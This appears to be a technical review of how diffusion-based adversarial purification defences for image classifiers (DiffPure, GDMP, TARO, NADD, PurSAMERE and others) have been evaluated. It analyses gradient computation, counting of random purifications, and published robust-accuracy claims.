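Kassis and colleagues stress that their attack needed only ten steps, but each step averaged 128 purifications, so it used more than six times as much computation per image as the attack that left 62.11%. Yiming Liu and colleagues ran a long PGD attack with their own gradient code and measured 48.93%, less than a point from the DiffGrad result. They had also traced part of the 62.11% to AutoAttack accepting images that fool the purifier once by luck. Extra averaging and the choice of attack can therefore explain the whole gap without any fault in the gradient.

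The comparison with Lee and Kim shows no gain either. Their main result for DiffPure, 46.84%, is slightly lower than DiffGrad's 48.05%, although their surrogate had only 20 steps. Kassis and colleagues quote 48.28% for the surrogate attack and describe their own result as slightly better. Lee and Kim's result and DiffGrad's can't be ranked, because the attack, number of steps, averaging and test images all differ, and the gap is well within the sampling margin. Kang and colleagues had measured 46.88% with DiffAttack, which is also lower than the DiffGrad result, a difference of three test images.

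Kassis and colleagues omit the full-gradient attacks by Chen and colleagues and the *ADBM* team, which had already lowered single-draw accuracy to about 45% with a larger classifier. They don't cite *ADBM*.

Kassis and colleagues ran a better test of the surrogate, using the same attack, the larger WideResNet-70-16 and a majority vote over ten purifications. DiffPure kept 43.75% accuracy under the surrogate gradient and 39.45% under the full one. The difference is 11 images, about what chance could produce between two samples of 256, though Kassis and colleagues describe it as unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. It is also smaller than the gap *ADBM* reports between its full-gradient attack and Lee and Kim's surrogate. The full gradient is probably somewhat better, but the difference is small.

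GDMP's fall from 24.53% to 19.53% amounts to only 13 images, but it is easier to explain, because DiffGrad includes the gradient through the guidance and the surrogate attack did not.

### Twenty purifications of the final image

Kassis and colleagues next repeated a stricter test from Yiming Liu and colleagues, with 20 attack steps and 10 purifications per gradient. DiffPure's accuracy fell from a published 56.25% to 30.86%, and GDMP's from 40.97% to 10.55%. These drops are among the largest they report relative to an earlier full-gradient attack.

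The two groups may not have counted failures in the same way. Kassis and colleagues purified the final image 20 times and counted it as a failure if any of the 20 labels was wrong. Yiming Liu and colleagues used the 20 purifications to choose which candidate image the attack kept, and their score of 56.25% almost matched their PGD score on single purifications. Counting any failure among 20 would have given a far lower score, judging by the worst-of-ten results of Wang and colleagues.

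The difference in counting could therefore account for most of the 25-point fall. It would also explain why DiffGrad's score dropped from 48.05% to 30.86% between the two tests, even though the second attack averaged far fewer purifications per step.

### Worst-of-ten and a useful control

The comparison with Wang and colleagues is closer because both groups used WideResNet-70-16, averaged ten purifications per gradient, and counted an image as lost if any of ten purifications failed. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for 100 steps and also put DiffGrad into DiffAttack and DiffHammer. The table gives worst-of-ten accuracy. In the plain attack row, Wang and colleagues used PGD and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack.

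| Attack | DiffPure, Wang (%) | DiffPure, Kassis (%) | GDMP, Wang (%) | GDMP, Kassis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 36.72 | 32.81 | 51.95 | 27.73 |
| Plain attack | 31.05 | 17.19 | 36.91 | 7.03 |
| DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 37.70 | 3.91 |
| DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 27.54 | 7.81 |

Kassis and colleagues list 36.91% for DiffPure and 31.05% for GDMP, but they appear to have swapped these two older figures. This makes DiffPure's fall look six points larger than it was and GDMP's six points smaller.

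The BPDA row is a control. BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient with the identity, so repairs to that gradient can't affect its score. Any change in the score must come from other differences between the two studies, such as the images, the attack or the purifier's settings. For DiffPure, the score under BPDA fell by four points, while the scores under the three attacks that use gradients through the purifier fell by 12 to 18. Better gradients therefore probably account for at least about eight points of each of those three falls. This is the best evidence in *DiffBreak* that the error in the surrogate code of Wang and colleagues mattered.

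For GDMP, the control supports the opposite conclusion. GDMP's BPDA score fell by 24 points, so much of its 30-point fall under the plain attack may be unrelated to gradients. Scores this close to zero also have little room to fall, which could hide part of the effect.

Kassis and colleagues compare DiffPure's worst-of-ten score with a clean accuracy of 89.06%, measured on one purification, which puts the attack's effect at about 72 points. Against the worst-of-ten baseline of 76.56% from Wang and colleagues, the effect is about 59 points.

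### Majority votes

Kassis and colleagues consider a single purification an invalid way to run the defence and recommend a majority vote over several purified copies, which adds little time if the copies run together. On one A100 graphics card, purifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128.

With a vote over ten purifications, the plain full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy and GDMP with 16.8%, while BPDA left them with 72.27% and 53.52%. The two attacks differed only in the gradient, so the gradient accounts for the gaps of 33 points for DiffPure and 37 for GDMP. Under worst-of-ten counting, the gap for DiffPure was 16 points, about half as large.

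*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how different purifiers respond to clean images, and its results support the usual explanation of BPDA's weakness. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image close to the original, while diffusion purifiers make structured changes to it.

The scores also changed with the number of votes (purifications checked), as the next table shows. Kassis and colleagues again used WideResNet-70-16 and a 100-step attack, averaging ten purifications per gradient in the first two rows and 128 in the last.

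| Purifications checked | DiffPure, any failure (%) | DiffPure, majority vote (%) | GDMP, any failure (%) | GDMP, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 | 5.47 | 32.81 |

The first row differs from the single-draw accuracy of earlier studies because the attack checks the defence at every step and stops as soon as it succeeds. With one purification per step, the defence therefore has up to 100 chances to fail. *DiffBreak* also reports the same two figures, 35.16% and 8.59%, for the test with 20 purifications of the final image, although Kassis and colleagues describe the two tests differently. Under either description, the 35.16% isn't comparable to the 45% from full-gradient attacks that purified the final image once.

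Stopping at the first success can also overstate how well an attack works against a majority vote. Suppose the defence mislabels an attacked image on 30% of draws. A vote over ten draws then has about a 5% chance of producing the six or more wrong labels needed to fail. But if the attacker holds a new vote at each of 100 steps, the chance that at least one fails is about 99%. The image would count as a successful attack, even though a fresh vote would usually label it correctly. A vote over 128 copies would almost never fail by chance.

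The rise from 39.45% to 47.72% may thus have two causes. Voting over more copies protects the defence better, as Kassis and colleagues argue, and it also removes lucky successes from the attacker's score. They could have separated these effects by saving the final images and voting on them again. The 47.72% figure is the better estimate of how well a vote protects against an attacker who submits an image once. It is close to the 45% to 48% that DiffPure keeps on a single draw under good attacks, so voting seems to protect DiffPure mainly against repeated attempts.

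The column for any failure shows how many images are hard to attack at all. Counting up to 128 failures per step, instead of ten, did not lower DiffPure's score, which changed by one image. About 45 of the 256 images, or one in six, survived up to 12,800 purifications during the attack without one wrong label, so their average chance of failure was probably below 0.03%. Luck doesn't explain their survival, but a stronger attack might still break them.

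Kassis and colleagues concede in their conference slides that worst-case counting understates robustness, but they still use it in the paper to argue that the single-purification defence has failed.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, Kassis and colleagues averaged each gradient over 16 purifications and checked eight. The table shows accuracy after 100 attack steps.

| Classifier | Purifier | Attack | Clean accuracy, one draw (%) | Worst-of-eight accuracy (%) | Majority-vote accuracy (%) |
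|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | Plain | 74.22 | 12.11 | 29.69 |
| DeiT-S | DiffPure | Plain | 73.63 | 21.09 | 32.81 |
| DeiT-S | DiffPure | DiffAttack | 73.63 | 25.00 | 42.21 |
| DeiT-S | GDMP | Plain | 69.14 | 20.70 | 32.83 |

With exact gradients, DiffPure's scores with these classifiers are 10 to 15 points lower than those Nie and colleagues reported, even under majority voting. The majority-vote scores are about the same as DiffPure's single-draw scores under the earlier DiffAttack. DiffPure therefore trails adversarial training on ImageNet under majority voting too, clearly with WideResNet-50-2 but within the sampling margin with DeiT-S.

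### Do DiffAttack and DiffHammer still help?

DiffAttack and DiffHammer are both based on the idea that the plain gradient is not enough against a purifier. Kassis and colleagues compared all three attacks on equal terms by using DiffGrad for each, and concluded that these two offer no advantage and can even weaken an attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under a majority vote over ten purifications.

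| Attack | DiffPure (%) | GDMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain full gradient | 39.45 | 16.80 |
| DiffAttack | 39.45 | 14.45 |
| DiffHammer | 38.28 | 25.39 |

The case against DiffAttack is fairly strong. It gained nothing on DiffPure and six images on GDMP, and on ImageNet it was nine points weaker than the plain attack. On the same classifier, it leads AutoAttack by 23.76 points when AutoAttack uses the adjoint gradient, but by 1.17 points when AutoAttack uses DiffGrad.

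DiffHammer's results are more mixed. On DiffPure it left 10.16% worst-of-ten accuracy, seven points less than the plain attack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to random variation and prefer to judge attacks by the majority vote, where DiffHammer led by only three images. Yet they call DiffHammer's nine-point deficit on GDMP significant. Both gaps are a little more than two standard errors on 256 images, assuming independent samples, so they should be treated the same way.

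DiffHammer's focus on the most vulnerable noise draws probably suits an attacker who needs one failure in ten much better than one who needs six. The scores on DiffPure and GDMP roughly fit this explanation, though DiffHammer had no advantage on GDMP under worst-of-ten counting, where every attack left robust accuracy below 8%.

Wang and colleagues had also claimed that DiffHammer beats other attacks within 10 to 30 steps. The re-runs allowed 100 steps, and only their final scores were reported, so they do not test this claim.

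### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kassis and colleagues put a theorem, numbered 3.1 in their paper, ahead of all these measurements. In it, they set out to show that an attack on the classifier behind a purifier is really an attack on the diffusion model. They take aim at a formula for an ideal purifier, which they credit to Xiao and colleagues:

Pr(x̂(0) | x) ∝ p(x̂(0)) · exp( −α‖x̂(0) − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),  with α taken at t*

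Purification is likely to turn the input x into the image x̂(0) if x̂(0) is close to x and is a likely natural image, as measured by the density p. It should therefore almost never output an unnatural adversarial image. Kassis and colleagues object that this argument assumes a perfect diffusion network, and that a real one makes errors an attacker can exploit.

The theorem concerns the quantity that the attacker wants to raise. Let τ be one complete denoising path from t* to 0, ending in x̂(0), and let c(x̂(0)) be the total probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels. The average over the purifier's randomness is

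Q(x) = ∫ c(x̂(0)) · p(τ | x) dτ

where p(τ | x) is the probability density of the path for input x. If everything is smooth, one can move the gradient inside the integral:

∇ₓQ = ∫ c(x̂(0)) · ∇ₓp(τ | x) dτ

In this form, the classifier only gives each path a fixed score, and the attacker raises Q by making the paths with bad scores more probable. Those probabilities depend on the diffusion network, and their gradient, ∇ₓp(τ | x), is hard to compute.

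The proof then describes the same randomness differently. Instead of a random path, take a list of random numbers ξ whose distribution doesn't depend on x, and treat the purified image as a function of x and ξ. The gradient becomes

∇ₓQ = E_ξ[ ∇ₓ c(x̂(0; x, ξ)) ]

which is the quantity that EOT estimates. The two expressions are equal, so ordinary backpropagation already does what a direct attack on the path probabilities would do. The slides by Kassis and colleagues put it as "The two attacks are equivalent!" and conclude that the robustness claims for purification are invalid.

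The equality is correct, but it is a standard fact about differentiating averages, and the proof uses no property of diffusion models. The equality also does not imply that an attack can succeed, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the purified number be u = a·x + σz, where z is standard normal noise, and let the attacker's score be u². The average score is a²x² + σ², with derivative 2a²x. Backpropagation averages 2u·a, which gives 2a²x. The path form averages u² · a(u − ax)/σ², which also gives 2a²x. If the purifier erases its input completely, then a = 0 and both expressions are zero, so the theorem still holds even though the attack can have no effect.

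Whether a purifier is vulnerable depends on how much of the input's influence gets through, which the theorem doesn't address. Kassis and colleagues also write the network's weights as depending on the input and describe the attack as modifying them. In an actual attack, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Describing the network's response to a new image as a change of weights adds nothing to the chain rule.

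Kassis and colleagues also use the theorem against DiffHammer. They argue that correct gradients let an attacker steer every random path, which contradicts a fixed division into vulnerable and resistant draws. But the theorem gives a direction for raising the average score, and following it can still leave the attacker at a poor point. Consistent with the theorem, following the exact gradient in the previous section's one-dimensional example, where draws fail in opposite directions, leads to a point where the defence never fails.

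The stronger claim in the abstract is that attacks make the purifier's outputs follow an adversarial distribution. Kassis and colleagues support it with robust accuracy and example images, but report no measurement of how far the purified images are from natural ones. Earlier measurements cast some doubt on the claim. Liu and Wei found that purification moves the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, and Chen and colleagues found that the purified image still showed the right object. However, a purified image can look natural and still fool the classifier.

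*DiffBreak*'s case against DiffPure therefore depends on its measurements. The premise that a diffusion network has exploitable errors is reasonable, and the 33-point gap between BPDA and the full gradient suggests that differentiating through the purifier matters.

### An attack with a different limit

Kassis and colleagues also ran a low-frequency attack, which limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure but doesn't limit the change to any one pixel value. It reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% for all ten combinations of purifier, dataset and classifier they tried. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% on CIFAR-10 for two other standard diffusion purifiers under the same attack. These scores are relevant to deciding which image changes a defence should withstand, but they can't be compared with the scores at 8/255 or used to judge how well anyone computed a gradient.

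## Testing newer purifiers, 2024–2026

The re-evaluations of DiffPure set a fairly clear standard for testing a purifier. The attack should use the full gradient, average it over random purifications, and run for many steps, and the evaluation should count failures according to how many tries an attacker gets. Some newer purifiers make this standard harder to meet because they use the input to guide denoising through a gradient computed inside the defence. An attack that mishandles this inner gradient can appear to use the full gradient and still miss adversarial examples.

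### Guided purifiers

DiffPure uses the input only once, when it adds noise. A guided purifier uses it again at every denoising step. GDMP, for example, shortens the distance between the half-denoised image and a noised copy of the input. One step of such a purifier is

xₖ₊₁ = m(xₖ) − s · G(xₖ, x) + noise,  with G(u, x) = ∇ᵤ d(u, x)

Here x is the input, xₖ is the image after k denoising steps, m is the ordinary denoising update, d is the distance, and s sets the strength of the guidance. The attacker needs the derivative of the final image with respect to x, and the chain rule gives it one step at a time:

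dxₖ₊₁/dx = (M − s · ∂G/∂u) · dxₖ/dx − s · ∂G/∂x

M is the matrix of derivatives of m. Without guidance, only M · dxₖ/dx would remain, which is the long matrix product that an attack on DiffPure computes. Guidance adds two terms, both containing second derivatives of d because G is already a first derivative. The last term is the effect of the input on each step that does not pass through the earlier steps.

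If d is the squared distance ‖u − x‖², the second derivatives are constants (2I and −2I), and an attacker could write them in by hand. If the defence measures the distance on the output of a neural network, computing the second derivatives also requires differentiating through that network.

According to Kassis and colleagues, differentiation software turns off second-order differentiation by default, so an attacker can easily leave out the guidance terms. The omission does most harm when a purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. In that case dx₀/dx is zero, and without the last term it stays zero at every later step, so the attacker gets no gradient even if the purifier is vulnerable.

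### Purifiers that optimise the image

Other purifiers drop the usual reverse process and treat purification as an optimisation problem. They start from the input, z₀ = x, and repeatedly change the image to lower a loss L that measures how unnatural it looks to a diffusion model or another network:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇L(zₜ)

The derivative of one step is I − η∇²L(zₜ), where the Hessian ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes how the purifier's correction changes when the image changes. If the software treats the inner gradient ∇L(zₜ) as a constant, the Hessian term disappears, and the derivative of every step becomes the identity matrix, as does their product. The attack then reduces to BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing the gradient. Treating the inner gradient as a constant has the same effect when the purifier uses the Adam optimiser, because Adam's step depends on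 the image only through that gradient.

A two-pixel example shows how much this can matter. Let L(z) = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² and η = 1. One step subtracts the average of the two pixels from each, so the purifier erases any change that moves both pixels equally and keeps any change that moves them in opposite directions. Suppose the classifier's gradient at the purified image is (3, 1). With the inner gradient held constant, the attacker gets (3, 1), and PGD raises both pixels. The purifier erases this change completely, so the loss stays the same. The correct gradient is

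(I − ∇²L) · (3, 1) = (1, −1)

PGD then raises the first pixel by a small amount ε and lowers the second by ε, and the loss rises by about 2ε.

Wesego and Rooshenas, who proposed the optimisation-based purifier in *TARO* in May 2026, call this fault a "graph break". It is easy to introduce in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, because the create_graph option of its gradient function is off by default. Unless the attacker's code turns this option on inside the purification loop, PyTorch returns the inner gradient as a plain number with no record of how it depends on the input. The purified image is correct either way, so the forward run does not reveal the fault.

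Averaging over more purifications does not help either, because every run omits the same term. Keeping the record uses memory, but an attacker can again use checkpointing, rerunning one inner step at a time. With Adam, the saved state must include the optimiser's running averages as well as the image.

### Two claims above 90%

MimicDiffusion, a guided purifier from 2024, reportedly had 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. When Kassis and colleagues re-tested it with the guidance path restored, it reportedly scored 2.73% if one misclassification in 128 purifications counted as a failure, and 25.78% under a majority vote. These scores correspond to 7 and 66 images out of 256, the sample size in their other tests.

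The drop is about 67 points even under the majority vote, the fairer of the two measures. Some of this drop may come from other differences between the attacks, such as the number of steps or the amount of averaging. Running the same attack with the guidance path switched off would show how much the path contributes.

Wesego and Rooshenas found a similar collapse in CLIPure, which optimises an image using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its developers had reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 91.1% for one version and 88.0% for another, under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255. When Wesego and Rooshenas kept the inner gradient differentiable, both versions fell to 0.0%.

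The remaining doubt is whether Wesego and Rooshenas ran the same defence as its developers. They compare their corrected scores with the published ones but do not report first reproducing the 91.1% with the faulty gradient. However, small differences in settings are unlikely to explain a drop from 91% to zero.

TARO's results table for the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier lists the likelihood-maximising purifier of Chen and colleagues at 71.68%, its score under BPDA. Wang and colleagues had already reduced that score to about 18% by differentiating through the purifier's optimisation.

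### TARO's proposal and its own scores

Wesego and Rooshenas propose testing optimisation-based purifiers with an attack that maximises the classifier's loss through the complete system, unrolls the whole inner loop while keeping the record of every inner gradient, and averages over random runs. They stress that CLIPure's failure does not mean all such purifiers are ineffective.

Their own purifier, TARO, adds noise to the current image at two or three different levels and denoises each copy. Heavier noise removes more of the attacker's change but also more of the image's detail. TARO combines the denoised copies into a target image, moves the current image towards it, and repeats. A variant, TARO-AA, adds a second network that models adversarial perturbations. Both versions average 20 purifications for each decision, which is a sensible way to limit failures due to chance.

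In the main test, PGD ran for 20 steps and averaged 20 purifications per gradient, but it approximated the gradient of the whole loop by that of a single step. This falls short of the proposed standard. Wesego and Rooshenas therefore also ran AutoAttack on 128 images, differentiating through the full loop. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 for the two-level versions of TARO and two older purifiers. Score-Opt-O optimises the image against a diffusion model at one noise level at a time, and AAOpt adds the network for perturbations.

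| Purifier | PGD, one-step gradient, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | PGD, one-step gradient, ℓ2 0.5 (%) | AutoAttack, full loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96 | 79.09 | 74.22 |
| AAOpt | 85.12 | 86.40 | 85.54 |
| TARO | 88.27 | 69.21 | 71.09 |
| TARO-AA | 86.91 | 88.19 | 87.50 |

TARO leads Score-Opt-O by 23 points in the first column and trails it slightly in the last. If the full-loop test used the ℓ∞ limit, the better gradient lowered TARO's score by 17 points and reversed the ranking, although AutoAttack is usually the weaker attack on randomised purifiers. But the results table does not state which limit was used, and its four scores are much closer to the ℓ2 column than to the ℓ∞ column. If the test used ℓ2 attacks, the 88.27% score has not been checked with full gradients.

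The 88.27% also calls for caution because TARO scored higher under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 than under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, although the ℓ∞ limit is normally much harder to withstand. In the same tables, DiffPure scores 51.25% under the ℓ∞ limit and 82.11% under the ℓ2 limit. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother and more spread out, so the heavily noised copy corrects them less completely. A penalty on disagreement between the denoised copies raised TARO's ℓ2 score to about 89%, which fits their explanation.

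A weak ℓ∞ attack would produce the same pattern. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Under an ℓ2 limit it normally uses the sizes as well, so small entries with the wrong sign weaken the attack less. An error in the one-step gradient could therefore weaken the ℓ∞ attack more than the ℓ2 attack. A long ℓ∞ PGD attack through the full loop would help decide between the two explanations.

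TARO also treats its target image as a constant when it updates the current image. An attacker who copies this shortcut into the backward pass loses the network's derivatives even with create_graph enabled, because the computation graph stops at the target. To check for this, Wesego and Rooshenas removed the shortcut and repeated the PGD attack, which lowered TARO's accuracy only from 88.27% to 86.51%. But removing it also changes the purifier's updates, and the attack still used the one-step gradient. A more direct test would leave the purifier unchanged and differentiate through the target only in the attack.

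The evidence for TARO-AA is stronger, with a score of 87.50% in the full-loop test. That test used 128 images, so the sampling error is about six points either way, and the score might fall under a longer PGD attack. TARO-AA also kept 90.10% under the low-frequency attack that had defeated every purifier Kassis and colleagues tried, though Wesego and Rooshenas could run that test on only 64 images. The BPDA result is uninformative because the attack lowered the score of the three-level version of TARO-AA only from 93.59% to 93.04%, which could mean either that the purifier is robust or that BPDA failed to estimate its gradient.

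### How other recent purifiers were tested

Three other recent purifiers use different gradients. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (June 2025) adjusts the amount of noise for each image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, January 2026) uses much more noise than DiffPure and corrects for the damage. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, February 2026) avoids secret noise. The table gives the main CIFAR-10 test of each alongside TARO's, at a limit of 8/255 and with WideResNet-28-10 classifiers. The draws column gives the number of purifications behind each decision.

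| Purifier | Date | Gradient | PGD steps | Purifications per gradient (EOT) | Draws | Clean accuracy (%) | Claimed robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with sample-specific noise | June 2025 | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 1 | 93.29 | 48.63 |
| NADD | January 2026 | Full | 200 | 20 | 1 | 90.22 | 59.52 |
| PurSAMERE | February 2026 | BPDA with the identity | 200 | 1 (deterministic) | 1 | 84.6 | 67.9 |
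| TARO | May 2026 | One-step approximation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 93.41 | 88.27 |

The claimed accuracy rises from row to row, but the rows are not comparable because the gradients used to attack the last two purifiers leave out much more of the defence than those used on the first two.

**Sample-specific noise.** This method estimates how far an image lies from the clean data, using the length of a diffusion network's output, and adds less noise to images that look clean. The evaluation ran Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, in which a shorter purifier supplies the gradient, on DiffPure with and without the method. With it, robust accuracy rose from 47.98% to 48.63%, a gain of about three images out of 512, and clean accuracy rose by 3.58 points. The results therefore support a modest claim of better clean accuracy at roughly the same robustness, which doesn't depend on the surrogate being exact.

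The test leaves open whether an attacker can exploit the choice of noise level. The attack recomputes the level at each PGD step, but the level is rounded to a whole number of noising steps, so ordinary differentiation gives no gradient through it. An attacker could add a loss term that makes the image look clean to the network, so that the purifier uses less noise, but the published attack has no such term.

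The same paper also reports a gain for GDMP, from 36.72% to 40.95%, but the test used GDMP without guidance because Lee and Kim had found that version the most robust. The result therefore provides no evidence about guidance gradients.

**NADD.** NADD uses a diffusion model that needs at most 38 denoising steps, which according to Nguyen and colleagues is short enough to differentiate in full. The attack therefore needs neither the adjoint method nor a surrogate. At high noise, the purified image could easily show a different object. To prevent this, each early denoising step mixes in a point close to the input:

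new image = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoised image) + w · (input + u)

Here u is a random vector whose length lies between two fixed limits, and w is a weight that shrinks during denoising and reaches zero before the end. The guidance uses no inner gradient, so the attacker needs no second derivatives. The input still enters directly at each early step, and an attack that uses checkpointing must include this path in its gradient.

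One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the attack worked as intended. When they kept mixing in the input until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation, a failure that an attack with useless gradients would not have found.

The comparison is also fair to older purifiers, because Nguyen and colleagues copied those purifiers' scores from Lee and Kim's surrogate attacks, which are probably a little weaker than a full-gradient attack. NADD's 3.7-point lead over gradual noise scheduling is still within the sampling error of 512 images.

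The comparison with adversarial training is less fair. NADD kept 71.09% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD, and Nguyen and colleagues count the AutoAttack score as a win over adversarially trained classifiers. The comparison should use the lower score. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in their table had a lowest score of 63.38%, about four points above NADD's.

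On ImageNet, the NADD paper reports results only for AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is 44.23% at a limit of 4/255, which the paper calls a record for both purification and adversarial training. AutoAttack may again be too weak. The paper lists DiffPure at 38.71% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-50 classifier, but the sample-specific noise tests measured 30.34% with the same classifier type and only 20 PGD steps. For gradual noise scheduling, the two attacks gave almost the same result (42.15% and 42.45%). A PGD test of NADD on ImageNet would show whether its accuracy drops as DiffPure's did or stays about the same.

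Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically for NADD to future work. Adding more random noise during denoising raised NADD's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. A test in which the attacker knows the noise, like the one by Yiming Liu and colleagues, would help show how much of this robustness comes from removing the perturbation and how much from keeping the noise secret.

Hoang and colleagues made PurSAMERE deterministic so that hidden randomness could not inflate its robustness score. The purifier searches for a nearby image that a diffusion-type network can reconstruct well after noise is added, working through 232 noise levels from coarse to fine. The noise samples are fixed in advance and known to the attacker, which avoids the problems of counting random draws.

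Their gradient is the weak point. They use BPDA with the identity because, they say, the purifier contains clipping and an iterative optimisation and is not readily differentiable. But clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and an attacker can differentiate through an optimisation by the method described above. This would take a lot of computation. Each of the 232 steps computes two inner gradients, because the purifier first moves to a nearby point where reconstruction is worse and then computes its correction there. Each inner gradient averages four noise samples, so one purification differentiates the network on 1,856 noisy images, and an exact attack would have to differentiate through those gradient calculations.

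PurSAMERE kept 69.08% accuracy with 20 attack steps on the full test set and 67.9% with 200 steps on 1,000 images. The small difference shows that extra steps barely strengthened the BPDA attack. A more accurate gradient might still lower accuracy substantially, because a longer attack repeats the same gradient error.

Hoang and colleagues compare the 69.08% with 39.16%, the best earlier score they list for an attacker who knows the noise, and label both as BPDA results. But the 39.16% comes from Yiming Liu and colleagues, who used the full gradient. Another of their purifiers, DiffPure with ADDT training, scored 51.63% in the same kind of test. The comparison at 200 steps has the same problem, because the scores for DiffPure and *ADBM* come from full-gradient attacks.

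Square Attack is also well suited to testing a deterministic purifier, because no random noise would disturb the attack's comparisons of loss values. If Square Attack reduced accuracy below 67.9%, that would show that BPDA had failed, and the test would not require computing second derivatives.
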